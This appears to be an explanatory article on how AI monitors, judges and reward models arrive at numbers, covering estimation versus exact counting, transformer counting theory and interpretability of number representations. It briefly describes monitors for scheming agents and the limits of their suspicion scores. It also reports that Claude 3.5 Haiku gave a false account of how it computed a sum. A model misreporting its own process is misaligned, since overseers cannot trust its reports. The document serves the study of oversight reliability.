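# Estimates and exact counts in AI oversight: how monitors, judges and reward models handle quantities

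## Estimates, exact counts and the numbers AI overseers report

AI models now check a lot of the work that other AI models do. A company that runs thousands of AI agents (models that act on their own, for instance by browsing, writing code or paying for things) can't have a person read everything the agents do. An overseer model (any AI model that checks another system's output or behaviour) reads it instead, and the person sees the result. Very often that result is a number, such as how many rules the agent broke, how much it spent, or how risky an action looks on a scale from 0 to 10.

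Some of these numbers come from an exact procedure, such as listing items one by one or running code, which gives the correct number if each step goes right. Others are estimates, which a model gives without such a procedure and which are right only to within some margin. A reader who sees "14 violations" can't tell from the number alone whether the model listed fourteen violations or formed an impression and wrote 14.

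Overseers come in three kinds. A monitor reads what an AI agent does and reports or scores anything suspicious or harmful, so a bad number means a missed problem or a false alarm. A judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs, in words or in numbers. A reward model produces the score used to train another model, which changes in whatever direction raises that score, so a bad number can shape how the trained model behaves.

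*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a monitor as a language model paired with a prompt. For each record of an agent's work, the monitor writes its reasoning and then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. If the software can't extract a valid score, perhaps because the model refused or ignored the format, the researchers enter a 5. A 5 in their data may therefore mean "moderately suspicious" or that the software found no valid score.

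### How a model arrives at a number

Language models read and write text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single digits, and models differ in how they split text into tokens. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, gave two small open models 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000. Llama-3-8B read 25 of them as single tokens, while Mistral-7B split every one into a leading space and separate digits.

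The model produces its answer one token at a time, doing a fixed amount of computation in a single pass for each token. If an overseer has to reply with a number immediately, without writing out intermediate steps, any counting it does has to fit within that fixed computation.

A model can get around this in two ways. The first is to write a chain of thought, which is text that comes before the answer. The model reads its own earlier text when it produces each new token, so the chain of thought can act as working memory, for example by recording a running total after each payment. The second is to make a tool call, which is a request written in a set format. Ordinary software carries out the request, such as running code or looking up a record, and returns the result as text that the model can read. Code that tests or computes a quantity without a model's judgment is a checker, whether a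 model calls it or an engineer runs it separately.

Written reasoning isn't always an exact procedure, though. A chain of thought that lists every payment and keeps a running total is one, even though the model can make a mistake on any line. But if the model just writes that spending "seems moderate" and then gives a figure, that figure is still an estimate.

### What the numbers measure

Some of the quantities that overseers report can be checked, such as the number of payments in a log, their total, and the number of files an agent deleted. Two careful people with the same log and the same definition of a payment will get the same figure, and so will a short program.

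Costs belong in this group only once they have been incurred, because future expenses can't be listed and added. A monitor can check the log to see whether an agent has spent more than $500, but whether it will do so later has to be forecast. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict, at each step of a task, upper and lower bounds on the budget they would still need, and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. Such forecasts can be scored afterwards against what the agent actually used.

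Risk levels and quality scores have no agreed unit. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) includes a monitor that reads a chat between two agents and checks whether one of them is revealing a value it was told to protect. The prompt defines a suspicion score from 0, meaning that the agent isn't breaking the rule at all, to 10, meaning that it is very likely breaking it. The low end of the scale describes what the agent did, while the high end describes how sure the monitor is. A 5 could therefore mean an even chance that the agent leaked the value, or that the agent has certainly offered to share it but hasn't done so yet. Even a careful reading of the chat couldn't show that 6 was the correct score and 7 was a mistake.

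The same work also uses a forecaster that returns a probability from 0 to 100, which is somewhat easier to check than a suspicion score. Nobody can check a single forecast of 70, but forecasts of 70 are calibrated if the event happens in about 70% of the cases that received them. A suspicion score can't be checked this way unless someone first decides what each level should correspond to.

Unitless scores can still be useful, because they can rank the worst transcripts first even if no individual value is "right". *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* uses a ten-point scale instead of a plain yes or no because the scale worked significantly better when only a few false alarms were allowed.

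Overseers also report totals of many separate verdicts, such as the number of conversations a monitor flagged as harmful in a month. The addition is exact, but each verdict is a judgment, so any consistent bias in the verdicts also biases the total.

### A $500 limit

Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $500, and the agent's log shows 23 payments that total $512.40. An overseer reads the log and reports that the agent spent "about $500". That estimate is accurate to within 3%, but it doesn't show whether the agent broke the limit, because the overseer would also have reported "about $500" for a total of $487. Listing the 23 amounts and adding them shows that the agent overspent by $12.40.

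In psychology, Weber's law holds that the smallest difference an observer can detect between two quantities is proportional to their size. The Weber fraction is that difference as a share of the quantity. An overseer that estimates an agent's spending with a Weber fraction of 0.2 could reliably detect only differences of about 20% or more. With a $500 limit, it would reliably notice overspending only from around $600, and with a $50,000 limit, the agent could go roughly $10,000 over before the overseer noticed.

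"Reliably" is a soft word here, and the mathematics makes it more precise. *Methodological aspects to be considered when measuring the approximate number system (ANS)*, a research review, gives a formula for how often an observer with Weber fraction w will correctly pick the larger of two quantities n₁ and n₂:

accuracy = 1 − ½ · erfc( |n₁ − n₂| / (√2 · w · √(n₁² + n₂²)) )

The complementary error function, erfc, measures how much of a bell curve lies in its tails. In this model, each quantity registers as a blurred value, the blur widens in proportion to the quantity, and mistakes happen where the blurs of the two quantities overlap. With w = 0.2, comparing $600 with $500 gives 74% correct, so "reliably" means about three times in four. Comparing $512.40 with $500 gives 53%, barely better than chance. The total would have to reach about $815 for the observer to be right 19 times out of 20.

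The formula treats both quantities as imprecise, but a $500 limit in an instruction is exact. Treating only the spending as imprecise raises the figures to about 80% for $600 and 55% for $512.40, which is still too low for the estimate to be reliable.

A more serious objection is that 0.2 may be the wrong value for an AI model. Cacioli measured it by asking models which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", stood for the larger quantity. Llama-3-8B had a Weber fraction of 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral-7B's was 0.53, which would put the noticeable overspend at about $265. The absolute difference between the quantities also explained Mistral-7B's answers better than their ratio did, so Weber's law may not describe them. (Both models had Weber-like structure in their internal representations, but that is separate from how they answer.)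 These are also small models by the standards of 2026, and comparing two phrases is a different task from totalling a log. The $100 figure is best read as an illustration of how proportional error affects a limit, not as a measurement of any overseer in use.

Umoh reported in October 2026, in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, that Mastercard is preparing for agents that watch ticket prices and buy seats within a set budget. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, lets a user sign constraints in advance and then leave the agent to shop alone. An overview of AP2 gives a budget as one example. The shopping agent is expected to be a language model, but the specification requires all validation to run in deterministic code (code that always returns the same result for the same input), so approval of a payment doesn't depend on anyone's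 estimate of the total.

Simple counters have also kept agents within budget in tests, provided that sub-agents sharing a budget had to take turns. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed incidents in which agents ran over budget on the fees for using AI models. The cases come from public GitHub reports, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is. In tests with a single agent, a four-line Python counter that refused any call that might exceed the cap had no overruns in 30 runs. When several sub-agents drew on one budget at the same time, an unguarded counter overran in all 30 runs. This happens because two sub-agents can both check the remaining balance before either has recorded its spending. A counter with a lock, which makes the sub-agents take turns, never overran.

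### How people estimate and count

People also have more than one way to arrive at a number. If a screen shows twenty dots for half a second, people can't count them in time, but most can give a sensible estimate. *Perceptual grouping, not covert attention, drives the connectedness effect in the ANS* describes a broad consensus that humans and many animals share an approximate number system, which follows Weber's law across cultures, ages and species. In the dot-comparison experiment in *On the functional independence of numerical acuity and visual working memory*, participants' error grew with the quantity, as the law predicts. Their average Weber fraction was 0.20, and it barely changed when the reference array doubled from 16 dots to 32 (0.22 and 0.19).

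Not all studies report a value near 0.2, however. *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense* puts the average for educated adults at 0.11 to 0.15. In *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks*, Guillaume and Van Rinsveld (2018) pooled more than 68 experiments and found values for young adults from below 0.10 to above 0.60, a spread so wide that they question whether the measure is valid for research. Psychologists also still disagree about the system itself. According to *Part–whole effects in visual number estimation*, some suspect that estimates of number arise from sensory information that isn't about number.

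When there are no more than about four items, people recognise the number at a glance and almost never get it wrong, an ability psychologists call subitizing. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Subitizing, unlike estimation, does not process sets in parallel*, found error rates below 3% for one to four dots of a single colour. When the display mixed colours and participants had to report the number of dots in just one colour, error rates rose to between 8% and 37%, even though that number was still four at most.

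People have to count to get an exact number above four, which is slow. *Task-irrelevant spatial dividers facilitate counting and numerosity estimation* reports that each extra item adds 200 to 300 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 80 in the subitizing range. The slower rate is roughly how fast an adult can recite the number words, which suggests that reciting them takes up much of the counting time.

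Counting also seems to be a learned skill. In *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) tested 30 adults among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, whose counting ranges vary widely. On a simple matching task, participants switched from exact to approximate answers at or below the highest number they could count. This is better evidence than most in the field because it compares people within one population, whereas earlier studies had to compare speakers of very different languages.

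The dispute over number words continues, though. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) reviews work with Indigenous Australian children which suggests that exact number can develop with little formal teaching. It also shows how easily outsiders can underrate a counting system. An earlier description of the Awetý language of Brazil listed five or ten number terms, but the researchers documented twenty. Twelve Awetý speakers did about as well as twelve speakers of Brazilian Portuguese on non-verbal tasks, including matching quantities up to 20.

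The parallel with AI overseers is loose, because data on people counting or estimating dots can't show how large a model's errors are. But an overseer that writes out each payment with a running total is doing something much like counting aloud, while one that gives a figure straight away has no such record to refer back to.

### When an estimate is enough

An overseer needs an exact count only when the error in its estimate could change the decision. Suppose its estimates of spending are accurate to within 20% and the agent's limit is $500. If it estimates about $80, the agent is within its limit, and adding up the receipts would be a waste of effort. If it estimates about $2,000, the agent is over the limit, and the overseer can decide whether to stop it without an exact figure, though it would need one if somebody had to refund the excess. If it estimates about $500, the true total could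 be on either side of the limit, so the overseer should list the individual amounts and add them up.

Applying the test requires knowing the margin, which often nobody has measured. It also helps to know whether an estimate tends to be too high or too low. The counters in Khan's tests also had to estimate, because the price of a model call isn't known until the call ends. By default they set aside four to six times the true cost. This is very inaccurate, but because the estimate is too high, spending stays under the cap. The drawback is that the extra money sits idle. On a prepaid account, a business whose agents use $500 a day would have to commit about $3,000. A more exact calculation brings the reservation close to the true cost but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call, so the better choice depends on whether the business is shorter of money or time.

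The test needs rewording for a suspicion score, because there is no true value to compare the score with. If a company sends every transcript that scores 7 or more to a human reviewer, the test is whether the same monitor would have given a flagged transcript a 6 when run again or given a slightly different prompt.

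## What has been proved about counting with and without written steps

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes text through a fixed stack of layers. Researchers have proved theorems about what a transformer can count in a single pass and how much writing down steps helps. The theorems cover simplified transformers and basic tasks, such as counting how often one token appears in a list. An overseer's task is harder because it must also decide what qualifies as a payment or a violation.

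In each layer, attention lets every token collect information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then transforms what each token has collected.

### Why a count turns into a share

Attention assigns a weight to every earlier token. A function called softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so the result is an average rather than a sum. If a log contains 8 payments and attention weights them equally, each payment gets a weight of 1/8, and the average of eight identical "payment" signals is one "payment" signal. With 80 payments, each weight falls to 1/80 and the average stays the same.

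In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) tested this explanation by removing softmax and layer normalisation, which also rescales values, from a one-layer transformer. After training on coloured grids of up to 6×6 cells, the altered model counted colours perfectly on grids of up to 100×100. The standard version got only about a third of the 6×6 grids right.

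Averaging preserves proportions. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that writing a list out twice doubles every count but leaves the average unchanged. A model with no information about token positions therefore can't tell the doubled list from the original, though it could still report what share of the actions were payments.

The count does survive in the size of the weights. If attention spreads evenly over n items and one of them carries a distinctive marker, the marker's signal arrives with strength 1/n. The rest of the network could recover n by dividing 1 by that share. The difficulty is that the shares for neighbouring counts lie close together:

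1/n − 1/(n + 1) = (n + 1 − n) / (n(n + 1)) = 1 / (n(n + 1))

The gap between 1/n and 1/(n + 1) is 1/110, or about 0.009, when n = 10, and 1/10,100, or about 0.0001, when n = 100. Ten times as many items make the gap about 92 times smaller. Two decimal places are enough to distinguish 1/10 from 1/11 (0.10 and 0.09), but distinguishing 1/100 from 1/101 takes four (0.0100 and 0.0099).

Computers store only a limited number of digits. Language models often use the bf16 number format, which keeps eight significant binary digits. In bf16, the shares down to 1/190 are all distinct, but 1/191 rounds to the same value as 1/190. This doesn't make 190 the limit for any real model, because real models have many attention heads and can do some steps at higher precision. Each extra binary digit roughly doubles the range.

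In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved a more general version that doesn't assume the model works with 1/n. They compare a sequence with a copy whose last token appears once more. If the model's information about position fades with distance, its final internal representations of the two sequences get arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. Once the difference is too small for the number format, the model must answer both the same way. In the open model Gemma 7B, the difference came close to that point after about 50 repeated 1s. Varying the digits delayed the collapse, which is somewhat reassuring for oversight because agent logs rarely consist of one repeated token.

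It is less clear whether limited precision is an obstacle in practice. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that, at any fixed precision, softmax can give non-zero weight to only a limited number of items, so a model could not weight all the entries in a long enough log equally. But according to *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), real transformers have enough precision to do this at practical lengths.

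### Width, vocabulary and context length

Yehudai and colleagues studied how counting depends on the width d (how many numbers represent each token), the vocabulary size m (how many different tokens exist) and the context length N. In their main task, the model has to report how many times the last token of a sequence appears in it.

They proved that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can do this perfectly if d ≥ m. The construction gives every token type its own coordinate. Take a log that reads "pay, read, pay, delete, pay", with one coordinate each for pay, read and delete. Averaging the five tokens gives (3/5, 1/5, 1/5), and multiplying by the length gives the exact tally (3, 1, 1). The feed-forward network then picks out the entry for "pay". (The published construction writes this step as a plain sum. With ordinary averaging, the model also needs to know the length,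 which positional information can supply.)

Language models usually have far more token types than coordinates, so some representations must overlap, and each token then adds a little to the tallies of others. If there are at least twice as many token types as coordinates, the error can reach the order of √N for an input of N tokens. For example, with 4,096 coordinates, there is some pair of tokens whose tallies would be wrong by at least 22 in a log containing 2,048 of each.

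A model can avoid the overlap by attending only to the tokens that match the one it is counting. This works if d is somewhat larger than the logarithm of m. If there are c matches, each gets a weight of about 1/c, and the feed-forward network has to turn 1/c back into c. Yehudai and colleagues do this with a network that uses four units for each possible count, so its width grows in proportion to N.

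They also argue that no narrower network would work, but the inequality behind that argument fails for counts above 3. The network approximates the curve 1/x with straight pieces, and one piece can cover many neighbouring counts. For example, a single line stays within half a unit of every count from 91 to 109. The number of pieces needed to count to N therefore grows roughly with √N, so counting to 10,000 takes on the order of 100. A fixed network still fails at large enough counts, but they are much larger than the published bound implies.

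The same work has a lower bound for transformers of any depth. If many token types share a space of limited size, two of them must be close together. Consider N copies of one of these tokens, or N copies of the other, each followed by the token to be counted. The correct answers differ by N, although the inputs are almost identical. A network whose output changes only gradually with its input must get at least one of them badly wrong:

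error ≥ N/2 − S·R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

R limits the size of the token representations, and S limits how sharply the network's output can change. The bound is stronger for larger vocabularies and weaker for larger widths. At realistic sizes it is very weak. With 128,000 token types and a width of 4,096, the second term is about 348 times S·R, so even if S and R were both 1, the bound would allow zero error for counts up to almost 700. S also multiplies from layer to layer, so it could be much larger in a deep network.

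A different task, reporting how often the most frequent token appears, gives a bound that holds however large the weights are, but only for a single layer. A model that can do this task can also tell whether any invoice number in a list occurs twice. Suppose Alice has the first half of the list and Bob has the second. To find out whether they share an item, they may have to exchange a number of bits proportional to the length of the list. One attention layer with h heads and p-bit numbers can carry only about d·h·p bits from Alice's half to Bob's, so d·h·p must grow in proportion to the smaller of m and N. The argument fails for more layers, because they can spread information across all the token positions.

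### What written steps add

Counting one by one takes a sequence of operations, each depending on the one before. The number of layers in a model limits how many of these operations it can do in a single pass. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, point out that writing a running total removes this limit, because the model makes another pass through its layers for each new token.

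Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how a transformer's abilities depend on the number of tokens it can write. In their proof, the transformer imitates a simple computer. At each step it uses attention to retrieve the previous state and the next piece of input, then writes the new state as a token. Each token carries out one step of computation, so a longer chain allows more steps.

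| Tokens written | Example for a 1,000-token log | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| Logarithmic | about 10 | At most problems that need very little memory |
| Linear | about 1,000 | Any task that needs a fixed set of states, and running tallies |
| Polynomial | about 1,000,000, if quadratic | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

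A chain of about ten written tokens adds little for a 1,000-token log, but one entry per token is enough to keep a running tally. The claim that chains growing in proportion to the input can do things a single pass cannot depends on a standard but unproved conjecture about circuits. The constructions also use slightly altered forms of attention and normalisation.

Merrill and Sabharwal show that a chain of thought that grows linearly with the input is enough for counting, but not that counting needs one. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear chain is needed to decide whether a string has more ones than zeros, in a model where little information can flow within each pass. Wherever the input is split, only a short summary and a few individual tokens from the first part can reach the second.

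Suppose the summary has three bits, so it can take eight values. Among nine first parts with different numbers of ones, at least two must have the same summary. Some second part would produce a majority of ones when added to one of these two but not the other, yet the model would have to give the same answer for both. The full proof also shows that the model can't get around this by using the few individual tokens, or any chain that doesn't grow at least in proportion to the input.

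Counting bit by bit solves the task with a chain of order n log n for n symbols, or in practice order n if the model can write each total as one token. In this setting, a monitor with a fixed reasoning budget must fail once its logs are long enough. The theorem doesn't specify how long that is for a particular monitor.

### The best accuracy without a chain

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys circuit complexity, the source of much of the theory of single passes. A circuit consists of simple logic gates wired together, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal has to pass through, one after another, before the circuit gives its answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth, however long the input is.

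*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that such a shallow circuit can reach. The researchers proved that a model whose chain of thought is replaced with filler can't exceed the ceiling, no matter how it was trained. They also proved that if a model beats the ceiling by 30 percentage points, no shallow computation can produce chains that match the model's own to within that margin. Once the chain is complete, however, they showed that a single shallow pass is enough to read off the answer.

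How well a transformer can count without written steps depends on its numerical precision. If precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, the fixed-depth circuits used to model the transformer include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Circuits with these gates can count, so the model doesn't rule out perfect accuracy. This class of circuits rules out only counting one by one, although Zhang and colleagues concluded from it that transformers can't count by internal computation alone. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that idealised transformers can also compare polynomials of counts, for example by checking whether the square of one count exceeds another count.

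With fixed precision, the circuits no longer have majority gates. On long random strings, no such circuit can do much better than chance at telling whether the number of ones is odd or even, and the proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture. In the limited-information setting of Tomlinson and colleagues, however, the same question is easy, because the summary only has to carry one bit, which records whether the count so far is odd or even. The two idealisations differ on which counting questions are hard, so neither can be a complete account of a real model.

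He and colleagues' clearest example of a low limit on accuracy involves tracking the order of five objects through a series of shuffles, which can leave them in any of 60 arrangements. Assuming a slightly stronger version of the circuit conjecture, no shallow circuit does noticeably better on long series than guessing, which is right 1/60 of the time, or 1.67%. Small transformers trained to write out each intermediate arrangement solved series of every length up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers erased these written steps, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%.

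These theorems also apply to overseers that grade another model's reasoning in one pass. If the reasoning lists every payment with a running total, each line follows from the previous total and one new amount, so a shallow grader can check all the lines in parallel and confirm that every check passed. If the reasoning contains only the final figure, the grader has to work out the answer itself, and the proven limits on doing that task in one pass apply to it.

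### From idealised models to trained ones

If no transformer of a given type can do a task, then no trained model that meets the proof's assumptions can do it either. Proofs that some transformer can do a task show only that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that their constructions don't imply that a model can learn to use written steps effectively.

Experiments by He and colleagues show how large the gap can be. They trained small transformers to do three tasks without written steps, each with 60 possible answers. On one task, which works like adding minutes on a clock, order doesn't matter, and the models were fully accurate at 128 steps. On another, order matters but full accuracy is still possible in theory. The models reached only 25% because training hadn't found the shallow solution. Much larger Qwen3 models, given the same tasks in words and without written steps,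 scored at most 3% on both.

Impossibility results apply only beyond some input length, so they can also understate what a model can do on short inputs. On the shuffling task, transformers without a chain of thought kept track of about 8 shuffles with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. An overseer could be reliable on a 50-step log even if the theorem guarantees failure on much longer ones.

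A model can also miscount without having reached a proved limit. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B represents a count almost perfectly inside the network, but in a form its output layer barely picks up. Writing steps down doesn't guarantee a correct count either. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count symbols one at a time, it often refused or jumped straight to a wrong total.

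## How language models represent and compute numbers internally

Researchers can see the mismatch in Qwen3-8B between a correct internal count and a wrong answer only by examining the model's internal state, the list of several thousand values it computes for each token at each layer. They mainly use two methods, probes and interventions. A probe is a simple formula, fitted on examples with known answers, that estimates a quantity such as a count from the internal state. An intervention changes part of the internal state while the model is running, to see whether the output changes. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, but an intervention can show that the model uses it.

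### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "36+59=" in a single pass. Most individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers, made of 30 million features that often respond to just one recognisable thing. They then mapped which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer.

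The map of how the model adds 36 and 59 has two parallel paths. The first estimates the sum's rough size. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into one for a sum near 92. The second path computes the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds into a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which feeds into one for a sum ending in 5. The model combines "near 92" with "ends in 5" and outputs 95.

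Neither path could give the answer alone, because the rough path is off by 3 and the last-digit path gives only the final 5, which 45 and 95 share. Combining them works if the rough sum is within roughly 5 of the true one, because 95 is then the closest number that ends in 5. If the rough sum were 88, the closest would be 85, and the answer would be 10 too low. So even a correct sum from a single pass can depend partly on an estimate.

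The last-digit step amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums, which the model also uses when the text doesn't ask for a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for 6 plus 9 helps the model predict the year 1995, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

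Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight with this method from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small part of what the model does.

### Asking the model how it did the sum

The researchers also asked the model to answer 36+59 in one word and then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But it had produced 95 using the same features as before, one set for the rough size and one for the last digit.

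Their explanation is that the model acquired the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which presumably describe the method schools teach. It learned to add through many small adjustments that made correct answers more likely, and nothing required its method to match the explanations.

If a judge reports 14 violations, its later claim that it counted them in the transcript isn't evidence that it did. A written list of the violations is more useful because a person or a checker can compare the entries with the transcript and count them again. That comparison would expose invented or missing entries even if the judge guessed 14 first and wrote the list to match.

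The experiment covers one sum and one model, so it shows that such accounts can be false but not how often they are.

### Logarithms, digits and helices

The two paths need information about a number's size and last digit. Researchers have given three different descriptions of how models store it.

Cacioli, who measured the Weber fractions of 0.20 for Llama-3-8B and 0.53 for Mistral-7B, argues that the models' internal states for numbers are spaced logarithmically. This means that pairs of numbers with the same ratio are equally far apart, so the states for 10 and 20 differ about as much as those for 100 and 200. This may be because small numbers are far more common than large ones in ordinary text, though Cacioli didn't test this by training a model on different text.

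Only the first of Cacioli's four tests clearly supported the idea in both models. It compared the distances between the internal states for different numbers. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing at every layer in the second half of both models, and the same was true for durations and physical distances.

The second test was the comparison task behind the Weber fractions. A third model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.18, but with a confidence interval of 0.04 to 1.53. On durations and distances, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were right 47% to 50% of the time, no better than guessing, even though their internal spacing was just as logarithmic. But the questions mixed units, such as 1 year against 200 days, and the models' internal states for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were quite different, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing sizes. Cacioli had planned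 a single-unit version for this situation but didn't run it. An overseer that reads a log with some times in milliseconds and others in minutes could have the same problem.

The third test used a measure of precision, the inverse of the distance between the internal states for neighbouring numbers. Cacioli predicted that this precision would fall as numbers get larger. It did in Llama-3-8B but not in Mistral-7B. The fourth test nudged the internal state in the direction associated with larger numbers. In an early layer of Llama-3-8B, this changed the model's answers about four times as much as random nudges did, although the change was under 3 percentage points. In a late layer, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the nudge had only 1.2 times the effect of random nudges. The two layers differed much less in Mistral-7B, at 2.9 times the effect of random nudges in the early layer and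 2.3 times in the late one.

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) started from models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added several numbers, about 80% of its wrong totals had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. If the correct total was 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831. A model that stored the total as an approximate magnitude should be more likely to answer 831, because it is closer to 833.

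Levy and Geva fitted probes that place each digit on a circle, like a clock face with ten hours, so that 9 lies next to 0. These probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Circular probes for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva also rotated single digits by half a circle inside the model, which should change 375 into 325, for example. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. An earlier method that treats the value as a point on a line worked in less than 1% of cases. Digit circles therefore affect the output, but Levy and Geva accept that models may store numbers in other ways.

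These two kinds of storage would lead to different mistakes in an overseer's report. An imprecisely stored size might turn a total of $833 into $820, while an error in a single digit could turn it into $633. A Weber fraction describes only the first kind of error.

The third description, from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combines a line with several circles. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable values that training sets). They described each number a from 0 to 99 by nine values:

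a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first value is a position on a line, and each pair gives a position on a circle that completes one turn every T numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The models can then add two numbers by adding their turns on each circle. For 36 + 59, the circle with T = 10 has 36 at 0.6 of a turn and 59 at 0.9. These add to 1.5 turns, which is the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add to 0.95, the position of 95.

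Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this structure. They ran the model on one sum, replaced its internal state for the first number with the nine-value helix description of another number, and measured how far the output moved towards the new sum. At the layer where this worked best, the description had 86% of the effect of swapping in the other number's full internal state. For multiplying by 1.5, it had only 66%. A generic nine-value summary did better than the helix on that task, on dividing by 5 and on solving a simple equation, so the model probably stores something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

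All three descriptions can be right, because an internal state has thousands of dimensions and each method picks out different ones. Cacioli found logarithmic spacing, and Levy and Geva found digit circles, in versions of the same two models. In the helix, the circle with T = 10 is a digit circle for the last digit, while the line represents the number's size. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths are also consistent with this, since one needs only a rough size and the other only the last digit.

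Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the line part of the helix was roughly evenly spaced from 0 to 99, but even spacing never gave the best fit in Cacioli's tests. Cacioli's point that a logarithmic curve looks nearly straight over short stretches can't explain this conflict, because logarithmic spacing would put 1 as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. The choice of layer may matter more, since Kantamneni and Tegmark measured the line just after the first layer and Cacioli concentrated on the second half of the network.

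*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every language model it examined. The same patterns appear in how often each number occurs in training text, so a repeating pattern alone doesn't show that a model has learned about digits. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a probe could read the last digit only from the transformer. In released models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, probes read this kind of digit information almost perfectly.

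### A running count inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model reads a number such as 36 directly from the text, but it has to compute a count itself. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a count that Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps without writing it out. When text has a fixed line width, the model tracks how many characters have appeared since the last line break so that it can predict the next break.

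Ten features cover character counts up to 150. One responds to counts of about 35 to 55, and another to counts of about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, much as human estimates become less precise for larger quantities. The internal states for successive counts lie along a helix-like curve. A probe could read the count with a typical error of 5 characters, so the representation is an estimate rather than an exact count.

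The model uses its internal representation of the count to predict line breaks. At a point where the true count was 42, Gurnee and colleagues replaced that representation with the average state for other counts, and this changed whether the model predicted a line break.

### Correct inside, wrong in the answer

In other tasks, a probe can read the right answer from a model that gives the wrong one. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models were right 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, while probes on them were right 94% to 99% of the time. Training on such questions raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. GPT-4.1 scored 94% without this training, but nobody outside OpenAI can probe it to check whether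 its remaining errors have the same cause.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) found a similar gap in counting. When asked how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times, Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Yet probes could read the count almost perfectly from nearly every layer of the smaller model, including layers where the wrong answer was already becoming the dominant prediction.

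Venkatesh traced the wrong number to a feed-forward block near the end of the network. In the 1B model, this block pushed the answer to 8 for every list length from 8 to 15. With the block switched off, the answer stayed at 8 for ten apples and became 16 for twelve, so other parts of the model must also contribute. The evidence is better for the 3B model, where replacing the block's output with an average from other lists gave 11 for ten apples and 13 for twelve. Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars made the 3B model answer correctly.

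The probe may have tracked the prompt's length rather than the number of apples, because each extra apple made the prompt exactly one token longer. Venkatesh also fitted the probe on only 13 prompts per model.

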